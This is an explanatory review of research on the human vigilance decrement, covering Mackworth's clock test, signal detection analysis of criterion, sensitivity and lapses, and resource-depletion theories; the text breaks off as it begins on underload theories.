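# Vigilance decrement: why people watching for rare signals miss more over time, and whether machine monitors do better

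## What a watchkeeping task is and what Mackworth measured

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how often or how quickly people detect infrequent signals as time on task increases. It occurs in watchkeeping, which is work where a person looks or listens for a long time and must report one kind of rare event. Radar operators, airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms all do this kind of work. Psychologists have studied the decline since the 1940s. Automatic systems now do some of the watching, but asking whether they also miss more over time only makes sense once it is clear what declines in people and how it was measured.

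The work began with a problem British aircrews had during the Second World War. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, they watched radar screens for blips from German U-boats. The operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of *Workload Transition*, reports that they missed blips more often as a watch went on, and submarines got past them to attack Allied shipping. Welford (1968), in *Fundamentals of Skill*, describes this as a general wartime problem in which, with radar and high-speed aircraft, the machine was no longer the main limit on what man and machine could do together.

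In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its operators were missing submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), he first examined the operators' working conditions and then recreated the essentials in a laboratory. The practical aim was to determine how long a watch should last. In the laboratory, Mackworth could count missed signals because he knew exactly how many he had shown and when, whereas nobody on patrol over the Bay of Biscay could count the submarines an operator had failed to see.

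### The clock test

Mackworth built a simple test that imitated the sweep of a radar beam. A six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved in a circle on a plain white surface. It jumped forward by the same distance once a second, but occasionally it jumped twice as far. The watcher's only task was to report each double jump, in some conditions for two hours.

Accounts of how often the double jumps came differ a little. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a popular account, gives about 12 per half-hour. The two agree if each half-hour had 12 double jumps in the first 20 minutes and none in the last ten. On that reading, 12 of the pointer's 1,800 movements in each half-hour were double jumps.

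These numbers are enough to fix the vocabulary of the subject. A double jump is a signal, the event that the watcher must report. Each of the other 1,788 jumps is a non-signal. The event rate is the number of events of both kinds that the watcher must judge per minute, here 60. Prevalence is the share of events that are signals: 12 out of 1,800, or about 0.7 percent. (If one counts only the 20 minutes in Shalev's description, it is 1 percent.)

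Suppose a watcher reports ten of the 12 double jumps and also presses the button three times after ordinary jumps. The ten correct reports are hits and the two unreported double jumps are misses, so the hit rate is 83 percent and the miss rate is 17 percent. The three mistaken reports are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is their share of the non-signals, three out of 1,788, or less than 0.2 percent. But three of the watcher's 13 reports, or 23 percent, were wrong. The two percentages differ so much because signals are rare, which leaves far more non-signals than reports.

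The event rate is how often the watcher must inspect something, whether or not it is a signal. A watcher at the clock has to inspect a movement every second, but a signal comes only about once every two and a half minutes on average. The event rate matters because detection gets worse, and the decrement tends to get steeper, when events come faster. If the number of signals is fixed, a faster stream also makes them a smaller share of events, so experimenters added signals to the faster streams to keep that share the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the higher event rate still hurt performance. The chapter's examples of a slow and a fast stream are five and 30 events a minute, and Mackworth's clock ran at 60.

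Whether a response counts as a hit also depends on how long the watcher is given to answer. *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation on Executive Function in Healthy Young Adults* describes a modern version of the clock with 16 small circles that turn red in sequence, for 525 milliseconds each. In half an hour the watcher sees 3,442 stimuli, of which 12 are signals, where the sequence skips a circle. A response within eight seconds of a skip counts as a hit. A later response counts as a false alarm, even though the watcher noticed the skip. A watcher who only slows down can therefore end up with a lower hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate.

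### How detection fell

Mackworth's watchers soon became worse at the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Shalev describes the same data as showing a drastic drop after the first half-hour, with performance low from then on.

Whether a 10-point drop in detection is drastic depends on whether one counts hits or misses. If a watcher goes from detecting 85 percent of signals to detecting 75 percent, the hit rate falls by a little under an eighth, but the miss rate rises by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 25 percent. The rise in misses is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how many submarines get through.

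Other laboratories also found that detection fell over time, but by different amounts, so the vigilance decrement has no single size. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, reproduces three curves that Jerison and Pickett assembled in 1963. In all three experiments, signals came about 30 times an hour and the watcher always knew where to look. Detection fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent in the first experiment, and from about 67 percent to slightly above 50 percent after two hours in the second. In the third, it fell from about 72 percent to roughly the same final level as in the second, in 80 minutes.

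The decline has a more consistent shape, usually steep early in the watch and flatter afterwards. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) collected 37 studies of simple visual signals and tried to plot them together. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found that the loss was small, developed rapidly and was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, drawing on his later work, gives 20 to 35 minutes for the whole decline, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

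Teichner complained that reporting results by the half-hour can hide part of an early decline. Suppose the true detection rate starts at 90 percent, falls steadily to 70 percent over the first thirty minutes, and then stays there. The average is 80 percent for the first half-hour and 70 percent for the second, so a table of half-hours would show a loss of ten points when the watcher had really lost 20. Shorter blocks would help, but with signals as rare as Mackworth's, a five-minute block contains only two on average, which is too few for a reliable percentage.

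Teichner was more critical. He called the decline "more presumed than established" and concluded that none of the available studies was really acceptable by his criteria. Participants had usually had little practice. Experimenters seldom measured properly how well people detected the signal outside the watch, and some participants did much better during the watch than in the pre-test meant to measure their best performance. These flaws are a reason for caution about the exact form of the curve, but a weaker reason to doubt the decline itself, which later investigators have found with a wide range of tasks.

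*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which people took longer to respond as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on. In the same year, Jenkins had people press a button at occasional flashes of light while they also watched a clock like Mackworth's. Over the session, they detected fewer double jumps and responded to the flashes more slowly. When they were responding to the flashes quickly, they also detected more double jumps and made fewer false reports. The drop in detections and the slowing look like two measures of one change, which is why the definition of the vigilance decrement covers both.

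A falling hit rate alone does not show whether the watcher has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, has become more reluctant to report, or has stopped looking.

### Group curves and individual watchers

All of these curves are averages over people, and an individual's record often looks nothing like them, partly because each half-hour has only 12 signals. One miss lowers a watcher's score by more than eight percentage points, so a ten-point loss is roughly one extra miss.

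Chance can easily hide a real decline in a watcher's performance. Suppose a watcher's underlying hit rate falls from 85 percent in the first half-hour to 75 percent in the second, and that each signal is an independent draw. The watcher would still have about a 36 percent chance of scoring at least as well in the second half-hour as in the first, and so of showing no decrement. Chance would also make some watchers who had not declined appear to have done so.

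Averaging can also produce a curve that describes the group accurately but matches none of its members. If ten people each watch well until some moment and then drop abruptly to a lower level, and that moment differs from person to person, their average declines gradually. So a supervisor can't infer from the group curve that each operator will watch well for 20 minutes and poorly after 35.

io9 describes one man who got an unheard-of score on the clock test and explained years later how he had "hacked" it. One case is little evidence of how people in general watch, but it suggests that they may differ in how they approach the task as well as in how well they do it.

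### What restored detection

Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch. In one arrangement, people watched for 30 minutes, rested for 30 minutes and then watched for another 30. Shalev reports that the break brought a full recovery. An hour after starting, people who had rested detected signals about as well as newcomers, while those who had watched without a pause missed more. The decline therefore depended on how long people had watched without a break, rather than on how long ago they had started.

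Similarly, in McCormack's experiment on response times, an interruption after 40 minutes made people faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

The telephone experiment is harder to interpret. The watcher monitored the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged the watcher to try harder. Waiting for a call lowered performance overall, as a second duty might be expected to, but detection rose sharply when the message arrived.

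Another of Mackworth's experiments suggests that encouragement doesn't work, although Shalev calls the telephone message motivating. Mackworth gave watchers a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, told them to be on high alert while it was there, and warned them to expect more signals. This had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* therefore lists the telephone call among the interruptions that reduced or removed the decrement, and reports that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing.

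The second reading seems more likely, though the experiments do not prove it. The telephone call was both an interruption and an exhortation, so either could have caused its effect. The danger zone provided the exhortation, but mostly in advance, and a warning heard an hour earlier may not have the same effect as a voice on the telephone. A call with a neutral message, at the same point in the watch, would separate the two effects.

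Telling watchers how they were doing, which psychologists call knowledge of results, also helped. *The vigilance decrement* lists it with the telephone call and the half-hour break as something that could reduce or even eliminate the decrement. This feedback is harder to give on a real patrol, where nobody knows which signals the watcher has missed, than in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows which jumps were double and can report a miss at once.

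The remedies show that two hours at the clock do not use up an ability that only a long recovery could replace, since one of the remedies was a single telephone call.

### What the decrement is not

Suppose an operator keeps watch on many mornings, always after proper sleep. On average, she detects 85 percent of signals in the first half-hour and 75 percent in the second. The decrement is this drop of 10 percentage points within a watch, so measuring it requires both figures.

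After a night without sleep, she might begin at 70 percent and fall to 55 percent. Her starting level is 15 points lower than when she was rested, but that difference is not a vigilance decrement, because she has not yet spent time on the task. The decrement is the fall from the first half-hour to the second, which in this made-up case is 15 points instead of ten. Sleep loss can lower the starting level, steepen the fall, or do both. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if they test tired people only once, for a few minutes.

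The effect of time on watch can also be confused with the effect of time of day. If a watchkeeper starts at one in the morning and is doing badly by half past two, the cause could be the 90 minutes of watching or the later hour. To separate the two, she can start at one on some nights and at half past two on others. If she does well at half past two when she has just started, but badly when she has been watching since one, the hour cannot explain the difference.

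After a day of heavy work, she comes to the radar with general tiredness. It would probably affect other things she does that evening and outlast a short break. The decline Mackworth measured went away after 30 minutes of rest, and his watchers had done nothing more strenuous than look at a pointer.

Eye fatigue is a more serious rival explanation. Teichner found larger losses when the signal was a movement, as it is on Mackworth's clock, than when it was stationary, and he attributed the extra loss to eye fatigue. Eye fatigue may therefore explain some of the decrement on the clock test. It cannot explain all of it, because Mackworth also found a decrement when people listened for sounds, which does not require sight.

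Hemmerich and colleagues try to distinguish vigilance from arousal, which people often treat as the same thing. They use arousal to mean a general bodily state of being awake and ready to react. Alertness is its psychological side, and one component of it drifts slowly with the daily rhythm. Vigilance is the ability to monitor for rare but critical events, so unlike arousal and alertness, it requires attention to one particular thing over a long period. Our operator can have high arousal but poor vigilance if she is wide awake, her heart still pounding after a rough take-off, and misses a blip because she is thinking about the take-off. On this account, too much arousal can impair performance just as too little can.

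The field has generally used these terms less precisely. Mackworth himself defined vigilance as a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond", which is closer to alertness in Hemmerich and colleagues' scheme. Drowsiness is also distinct from the decrement but may be one of its causes. The same review holds that watching requires a certain level of arousal, so if an operator grows drowsy over two quiet hours, her drowsiness may well be part of why she misses more.

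Hemmerich and colleagues also distinguish vigilance from sustained attention. Driving down an empty motorway requires vigilance, since almost nothing calls for a response, while driving through a city at rush hour requires sustained attention. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Modern experiments produce declines within minutes, often by making the task harder, and Shalev thinks it is an open question whether these are the same phenomenon as declines over most of an hour. If they are not, much recent laboratory work is about something other than the radar operator's problem.

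## Three causes of a falling detection rate

A watcher's hit rate may fall because the watcher discriminates signals less well, becomes more reluctant to report them, or stops looking for part of the time. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have distinguished the first two causes using signal detection theory, which analyses uncertain decisions by counting false alarms as well as hits. The third cause is harder to identify this way, and much of the disagreement about the decrement comes from that difficulty.

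### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Each time a radar operator looks at her screen, she gets an impression of how much it looks as though a submarine is there. Her impressions vary even when the situation is the same, because sea clutter sometimes resembles a blip and a real blip is sometimes faint. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains for vigilance researchers, places these impressions on one scale of evidence. Impressions of non-signals form a bell curve around a low average, and impressions of signals form another around a higher average. The curves overlap, so empty sea can sometimes look more like a submarine than a real one does. The operator reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cutoff.

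The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-signal curve above it. Raising the cutoff lowers both rates. If the two curves move apart, hits can rise while false alarms fall. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1961 symposium where a participant told the psychologist Donald Broadbent that practice had produced this pattern, and supposed that Broadbent would call it a stricter criterion. Broadbent said no and drew the curves on a blackboard to show that practice had moved them apart.

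Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages up to the cutoff. Nobody can observe either one directly, but if both curves are normal and equally wide, they follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 84 percent, and −2 for 2.3 percent.

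Suppose the operator reports 84 percent of signals and 2.3 percent of non-signals. The 84 percent puts her cutoff one standard deviation below the signal average, and the 2.3 percent puts it two standard deviations above the non-signal average. The averages are therefore three standard deviations apart, so d′ is 3. Her cutoff is 0.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages, so c is 0.5. A positive c means that she leans towards not reporting a signal, which may be sensible when signals are rare.

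### One fall in hits, three explanations

By the end of the watch, her hit rate has fallen to 69 percent. The table shows three ways this could happen. Its last column gives the number of false alarms to expect from 290 non-signals.

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
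| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| Lapses, 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

In the first case she sees as well as before but has raised her cutoff by half a standard deviation. She has fewer hits and about three-quarters fewer false alarms.

In the second case the signal curve has moved half a standard deviation closer to the non-signal curve. Her cutoff is still two standard deviations above the non-signal average, so false alarms stay at 2.3 percent. But c rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which has moved down. A rise in c therefore does not prove that a watcher has become more cautious. If c had stayed at 0.5, d′ would have had to fall to 2.0 to produce the same hit rate, and false alarms would have risen to 6.7 percent.

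In the third case, she does not process the display at all for 18 percent of the time and reports nothing during those periods, so both rates fall to 82 percent of what they were. Her sensitivity and cutoff have not changed. But the formulas assume that she examined every event, so they give a lower sensitivity and a stricter cutoff, with almost the same values as in the second case.

A short session yields too few false alarms to separate these explanations for one person. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) showed people ten signals and 290 non-signals in each ten-minute block. With the numbers in the table, the operator would make about two false alarms per block if her criterion had risen and between six and seven if her sensitivity had fallen. An experimenter who blamed the criterion when the count was three or lower, and sensitivity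 when it was higher, would be wrong by chance about one time in ten, whichever was the true cause.

Lower sensitivity and lapses would produce false alarm counts that differ by only about one per block. For that difference to be twice the usual chance variation, a single watcher would have to see nearly 5,000 non-signals, which would take almost three hours at Gartenberg and colleagues' pace of 30 events a minute. A watcher is unlikely to stay in the same state that long, so researchers combine data from many people.

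### The dispute of 1963

*The vigilance decrement* traces a debate that began when two pairs of researchers published opposite conclusions in the same year. Broadbent and Gregory had people watch and listen for signals, and concluded that time on task made people's criterion for reporting a signal stricter but did not change their sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity, measured as d′, fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where watchers had to pick out the signal from a set of options, so a reluctance to report could not lower their scores.

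Broadbent and Gregory had explained why hits fall during a watch, but hits did not fall in their own experiment. They tried again in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds, where the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Watchers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Counting only the "sure" reports shows how watchers would have done with a strict cutoff, and adding the "unsure" ones shows how they would have done with a laxer one. The resulting pairs of hit and false-alarm rates trace out a curve, the receiver operating characteristic, which gives a more reliable estimate of sensitivity than a single pair. Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in d′.

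They suggested that sensitivity might fall only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. In their review, Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found the decline at every level of difficulty they tried, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

Jane Mackworth's later experiments gave a better clue. In 1965 she also used brighter flashes as signals, and sensitivity (d′) fell when the non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared her smooth clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used in the original experiments. Sensitivity declined only on the smooth clock. If that comparison is right, lost sensitivity may explain little of the best-known decrement in the field.

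Other experiments in the 1960s mostly supported Broadbent. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while d′ stayed the same. By 1977 Swets, who helped develop the theory, had reviewed about 30 more applications of it. He concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that this change often explained the whole decline. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

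Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised the third possibility, stressing the watcher's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. Someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams makes fewer reports, both correct and false, for a while. None of the early analyses could separate such periods from a change in criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

### Fast events and remembered standards

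In 1979 Parasuraman proposed a rule for when sensitivity falls. He sorted published vigilance tasks by whether people watched or listened, whether they monitored one source or several, how fast events came, and what kind of comparison each judgement required. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as with Baddeley and Colquhoun's six disks. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory, as when deciding whether a flash is brighter than usual. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Parasuraman found declines in sensitivity only in successive tasks with a high event rate. Swets defined a high rate as at least one event every 2.5 seconds. Even tasks that met both conditions did not always show the decline.

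Parasuraman tested the rule with sounds, which came 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive task, every event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. He kept the share of signals equal at both speeds and asked for a confidence rating after every event. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion, but sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task.

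Only the simultaneous task had involved finding a sound in noise, so the noise could also have explained the result. He therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of lights and no noise. Sensitivity fell when people had to notice that both lights were dimmer than usual, but not when one light was dimmer than the other or when a small circle appeared inside one of them. The rule partly explains the early conflict, although Broadbent and Gregory's flashes, at about 17 a minute, were too slow to test it.

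A larger survey suggested that losses of sensitivity were much more common than the rule allowed. See and colleagues (1995) collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the variability in the data. The mean result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss. A result of 0.73 means that sensitivity fell by about three-quarters of the study's own unit of variability, not by 0.73 d′ units. The mean exceeds the median partly because a few conditions had very large effects, including one near 5.

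Their data supported part of Parasuraman's rule. For successive judgements of physical properties such as brightness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. But it also rose, to about 0.5, for simultaneous judgements of letters or digits. For successive judgements of symbols and simultaneous judgements of physical properties, the predicted loss fell slightly as events came faster. On this evidence, memory and speed matter, but their effects depend on what people are judging.

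Memory may also matter because comparing something with a remembered standard can take longer, and many experiments count a late answer as a miss. Gartenberg and colleagues gave 57 people either a simultaneous or a successive task with coloured letters, after adjusting how long the letters stayed on screen so that both tasks were equally hard at the start. Over 40 minutes, the successive task produced a steeper decline only when the analysis imposed a deadline on responses. Earlier researchers may therefore have mistaken some slowness in successive tasks for lost sensitivity. However, the comparison involved fewer than 30 people per task, and the letters were far enough apart that people had to move their eyes, which many laboratory tasks do not require.

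### When false alarms are already near zero

In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson advised researchers to use weak signals and aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent, because a rate based on one or two errors is unreliable. Many researchers did not follow this advice, and Jerison doubted that they should. He recalled that the psychologist Donald Norman had suggested getting watchers to make more false alarms. Jerison objected that the rarity of false alarms was a fact about vigilance that a theory ought to explain, and that changing the task to suit the theory might remove what made Mackworth's clock a good test of watchkeeping.

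False alarms cannot fall below zero, so if a watcher makes almost none to begin with, a stricter criterion can lower only her hits. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity even though only her criterion has changed.

The size of this error depends partly on how researchers handle a rate of exactly zero, for which z is infinite. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, use blocks of 15 signals and 75 non-signals and replace a rate of zero with 1 percent. If a watcher's true d′ stays at 3.5 while her criterion rises from 0.75 to 1.25, her hit rate again falls from 84 to 69 percent, and more often than not she makes no false alarms in either block. When she makes none, the calculation gives a d′ of 3.3 in the first block and 2.8 in the second, even though her sensitivity has not changed.

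Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 against what they called "modern" vigilance tasks, which tend to be short and easy. To test it, they had people watch a stream of words and report any four-legged creature. For one group, all the non-signals were everyday objects. For the other, some were lures that appeared as often as the signals, such as creatures without four legs. *The vigilance decrement* reports that both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted every response. When they compared signals with lures alone, where false alarms were common enough for a drop to show, the loss disappeared and only the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

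Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, objected to Thomson and colleagues' theory, method and procedure. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues passed over large parts of the literature. The choice of task is also questionable. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point out that when categories are clear-cut, as with odd and even digits, errors are more likely to be guesses or slips than the result of weak evidence. The same seems true when people look for easily readable words that name four-legged animals. An experiment in which sensitivity had little room to fall cannot show that sensitivity never falls when people look for a faint blip.

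The floor effect itself is harder to dismiss. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis by Luna and colleagues of a large set of results from a computerised attention test. Sensitivity appeared to decline only in people whose false-alarm rates started near zero.

Some measures of sensitivity introduce errors. Many researchers have used A′, an alternative to d′ that supposedly avoids assumptions about the shape of the curves. In simulations by McCarley and colleagues (2021), A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed fixed. A different correction, which adds half a response to each count before calculating, worked well when false alarms were near zero. See and colleagues' survey included any study that reported a measure of sensitivity, so their average probably includes some of these artificial losses, but it's impossible to tell how many from the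 average alone.

### Varying the strength of the signal

Lapses remain a problem even when false alarms are plentiful, because one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to determine sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and guessing rate. Experimenters can get more data by showing signals of different strengths and plotting how often people report each one, which produces an S-shaped psychometric curve. As Gyles and colleagues explain, a stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses and guesses change the levels at which it flattens out.

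The operator's three possible declines show why this helps. Her hit rate for ordinary blips was 69 percent whatever the cause. At the start of the watch, she would almost never miss a blip twice as strong. With a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity, she still reports more than 99 percent of these stronger blips. If she is lapsing 18 percent of the time, she reports only 82 percent, because she misses even strong signals when she isn't looking. Blips half as strong as ordinary ones distinguish the other two causes. She reports 31 percent of them at the start of the watch, but 16 percent with the stricter criterion and 23 percent with lower sensitivity.

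McCarley and Yamani applied this method to 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), comparing the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found evidence for all three causes. This is serious evidence against the claim that losses of sensitivity are spurious, because the method was designed to avoid confusing them with lapses.

Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez then applied the same analysis to existing data from 553 people, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*. Participants had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual place. Their criterion became stricter and their lapses increased, but their sensitivity did not change. The researchers suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had needed to remember a standard, and that their memory of it, rather than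 their perception, had become less exact. That would fit Parasuraman's finding about successive tasks.

Further experiments by McCarley, Yamani and their collaborators have mostly provided evidence against a loss of sensitivity. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues preregistered their study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (2023), and again attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

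The most demanding test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint with 356 participants. They had to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. The marks appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, conditions that the researchers chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The researchers found decisive evidence against such a loss. Instead, people became more cautious, lapsed more often and, when they lapsed, were less likely to guess that a signal was there. Since people had to compare each gap with a remembered size, the lack of a sensitivity loss counts against the idea that any fast task requiring such a comparison reduces sensitivity. A reanalysis also attributed an earlier study's apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified statistical model.

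Lapses are harder to recognise when the watcher sometimes guesses during them. If the operator presses the button on a tenth of the events she fails to process, her false-alarm rate is 3.7 percent instead of 1.9 percent. Her hits have fallen and her false alarms have risen, a pattern normally taken for a loss of sensitivity.

The hit rate can also hold steady while lapses become more frequent, if other changes offset them. Gyles and colleagues had 180 people look at sets of four numbers for 12 minutes and decide whether each set came from a source with a higher or lower average. Hits and false alarms barely changed between the first four minutes and the last four. Yet the estimated lapse rate rose from 5 to 7 percent of events, and the chance of guessing "signal" during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 percent. Together, these roughly doubled the share of events on which people lapsed and did not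 answer "signal", from 1.5 to about 3 percent. Meanwhile, people's estimates of the averages became more accurate, which helped them detect signals. Lapses were also too rare in this task to reduce detection much.

### Where the dispute stands

In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false alarm rates, lapses and guesses can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not. They still consider it unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity does not fall in any kind of watch, and want researchers to repeat the classification work of Parasuraman and of See and colleagues with methods that avoid these errors. Hemmerich and colleagues, reviewing the same psychometric studies that year, describe only the criterion and lapses as robust contributors to the decrement. The two reviews are compatible. A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses are now better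 supported than a loss of sensitivity in the tasks that researchers have tested properly, but those tasks are few, and most last minutes rather than hours.

In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which people made more false alarms when comparing two lines on the screen than when comparing lines with a remembered length. The researchers had expected the opposite. In the on-screen task, false alarms rose from 2.6 to 3.6 percent between the first and second quarters of the session, while overall accuracy fell. A stricter criterion would have lowered false alarms, so something else must have been at work. The older measures can easily leave open whether it was lower sensitivity or more guessing.

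Robison and colleagues had 293 people look for a zero among flashed letters for nine minutes without feedback. Over five blocks, d′ fell by about 0.17 per block, and false alarms, if anything, rose slightly. In a later experiment with a more accurate group, hits and d′ fell again, but false alarms hardly changed. The first pattern fits lower sensitivity or guessing during lapses. The second could also reflect a stricter criterion, with false alarms already too rare to fall much further. The researchers also describe a shift towards caution, but their printed slopes for c are negative, which by their formula would mean less caution. The fall in hits suggests that the description is right and the signs are wrong. Because all the signals were equally strong, the results cannot show how often people had stopped looking.

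## Why attention falls and what restores it

As a watch goes on, people become more reluctant to report signals and lapse more often, but neither change explains why time on the task has this effect. Watchers might run short of a mental resource, grow bored, lose control over their attention, stop finding the task worth the effort, or learn that signals are rarer than they first assumed. These imply different remedies, so seeing which remedies work can help to test the explanations.

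### A resource that runs down

According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that draws on a limited supply of mental resources. A continuous watch leaves no time to replenish the supply, so the watcher has less and less available for each event. Detection should therefore fall faster when judgements are harder or events come more quickly.

Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) consider depletion better supported than boredom theories (*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). People usually find watches effortful, tiring and stressful, which would be strange if the work were merely too easy. Several experiments have also found steeper declines when the task was more demanding, and Hemmerich and colleagues report in their review that sleep loss seems to worsen the decline.

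The physical evidence comes mostly from blood flow. Several groups have used ultrasound to measure how fast blood moves through the brain's arteries, and found that it slows during a watch, mainly in the right hemisphere. Blood carries glucose, the brain's main fuel, so some of these researchers concluded that the resource is metabolic. But blood flow might also fall because the watcher has stopped working so hard. Recording blood flow and detection together cannot show which change caused the other.

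Guidetti and colleagues identify the resource with glycogen, a form of glucose stored in astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. Neurons can use up to 85 percent of this glycogen when the blood does not supply enough energy. If each event uses some glycogen, a faster stream of events should deplete it sooner.

Hemmerich and colleagues think more experiments are needed to establish whether glucose or glycogen plays any causal role. They cite a finding that low blood sugar had no effect on tasks requiring sustained attention, and suggest that glycogen might have made up the shortfall. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it would fit the results whether or not performance fell, unless researchers also measured glycogen.

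Most versions of the theory do not specify a substance. *Individual differences in brain attention networks* raises the objection that resources are hard to define and measure precisely. If a researcher infers from a fall in detection that resources have run down, the depletion cannot then explain the fall.

When the theory does make a definite prediction, the prediction has sometimes been wrong. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and others with pairs of digits. In one version, people looked for pairs in which one digit was slightly smaller than the other. In the other, they had to remember the size of the previous pair and report when the new one was smaller. Remembering should have used up resources faster, but performance declined more steeply when people didn't have to remember.

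Curley and colleagues found a lower false-alarm rate when people had to remember a length, which also fits the theory poorly. Their computer simulations suggest that the extra memory work can help because someone who already has the target length in mind when the lines appear has less to work out afterwards.

Some depletion theorists have responded by proposing several resources instead of one. In Wickens's version, sight and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do different stages of processing, and performance declines fastest when all of a task's demands fall on the same resource. This could explain why adding a memory task sometimes worsens the decrement only when it uses the same kind of material as the watch. However, Hemmerich and colleagues' review also cites experiments that found no such effect, and each added resource gives the theory another way to explain results that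 don't fit.

Electrical recordings from the scalp give some idea of which stage of processing changes. Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, had 32 people watch for aircraft on a collision course in a simplified radar display. A new display appeared every two seconds for 40 minutes, and 3.3 percent of the displays were signals. Between the first and last ten minutes, average d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and c rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

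The brain's early response to each display, which begins within a fifth of a second and is associated with visual attention, grew stronger over the watch, although the researchers had expected it to weaken. A later response to signals, linked to evaluating and categorising what one has seen, became weaker and slower. The people in whom it weakened most also tended to lose the most sensitivity, as measured by d′. This counts against the idea that the watchers' eyes had simply stopped delivering the information. In the researchers' model, the decrement results from microlapses, brief gaps in goal-directed thinking that become more common as central resources run down.

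### Boredom and wandering thoughts

Underload theories instead hold that attention falls because watching gives people too little to do. In the mindlessness version, associated with the psychologist Ian Robertson, monotony leads people to do the task automatically, without paying much attention to it. The mind-wandering version adds that their attention shifts elsewhere, usually to their own thoughts.

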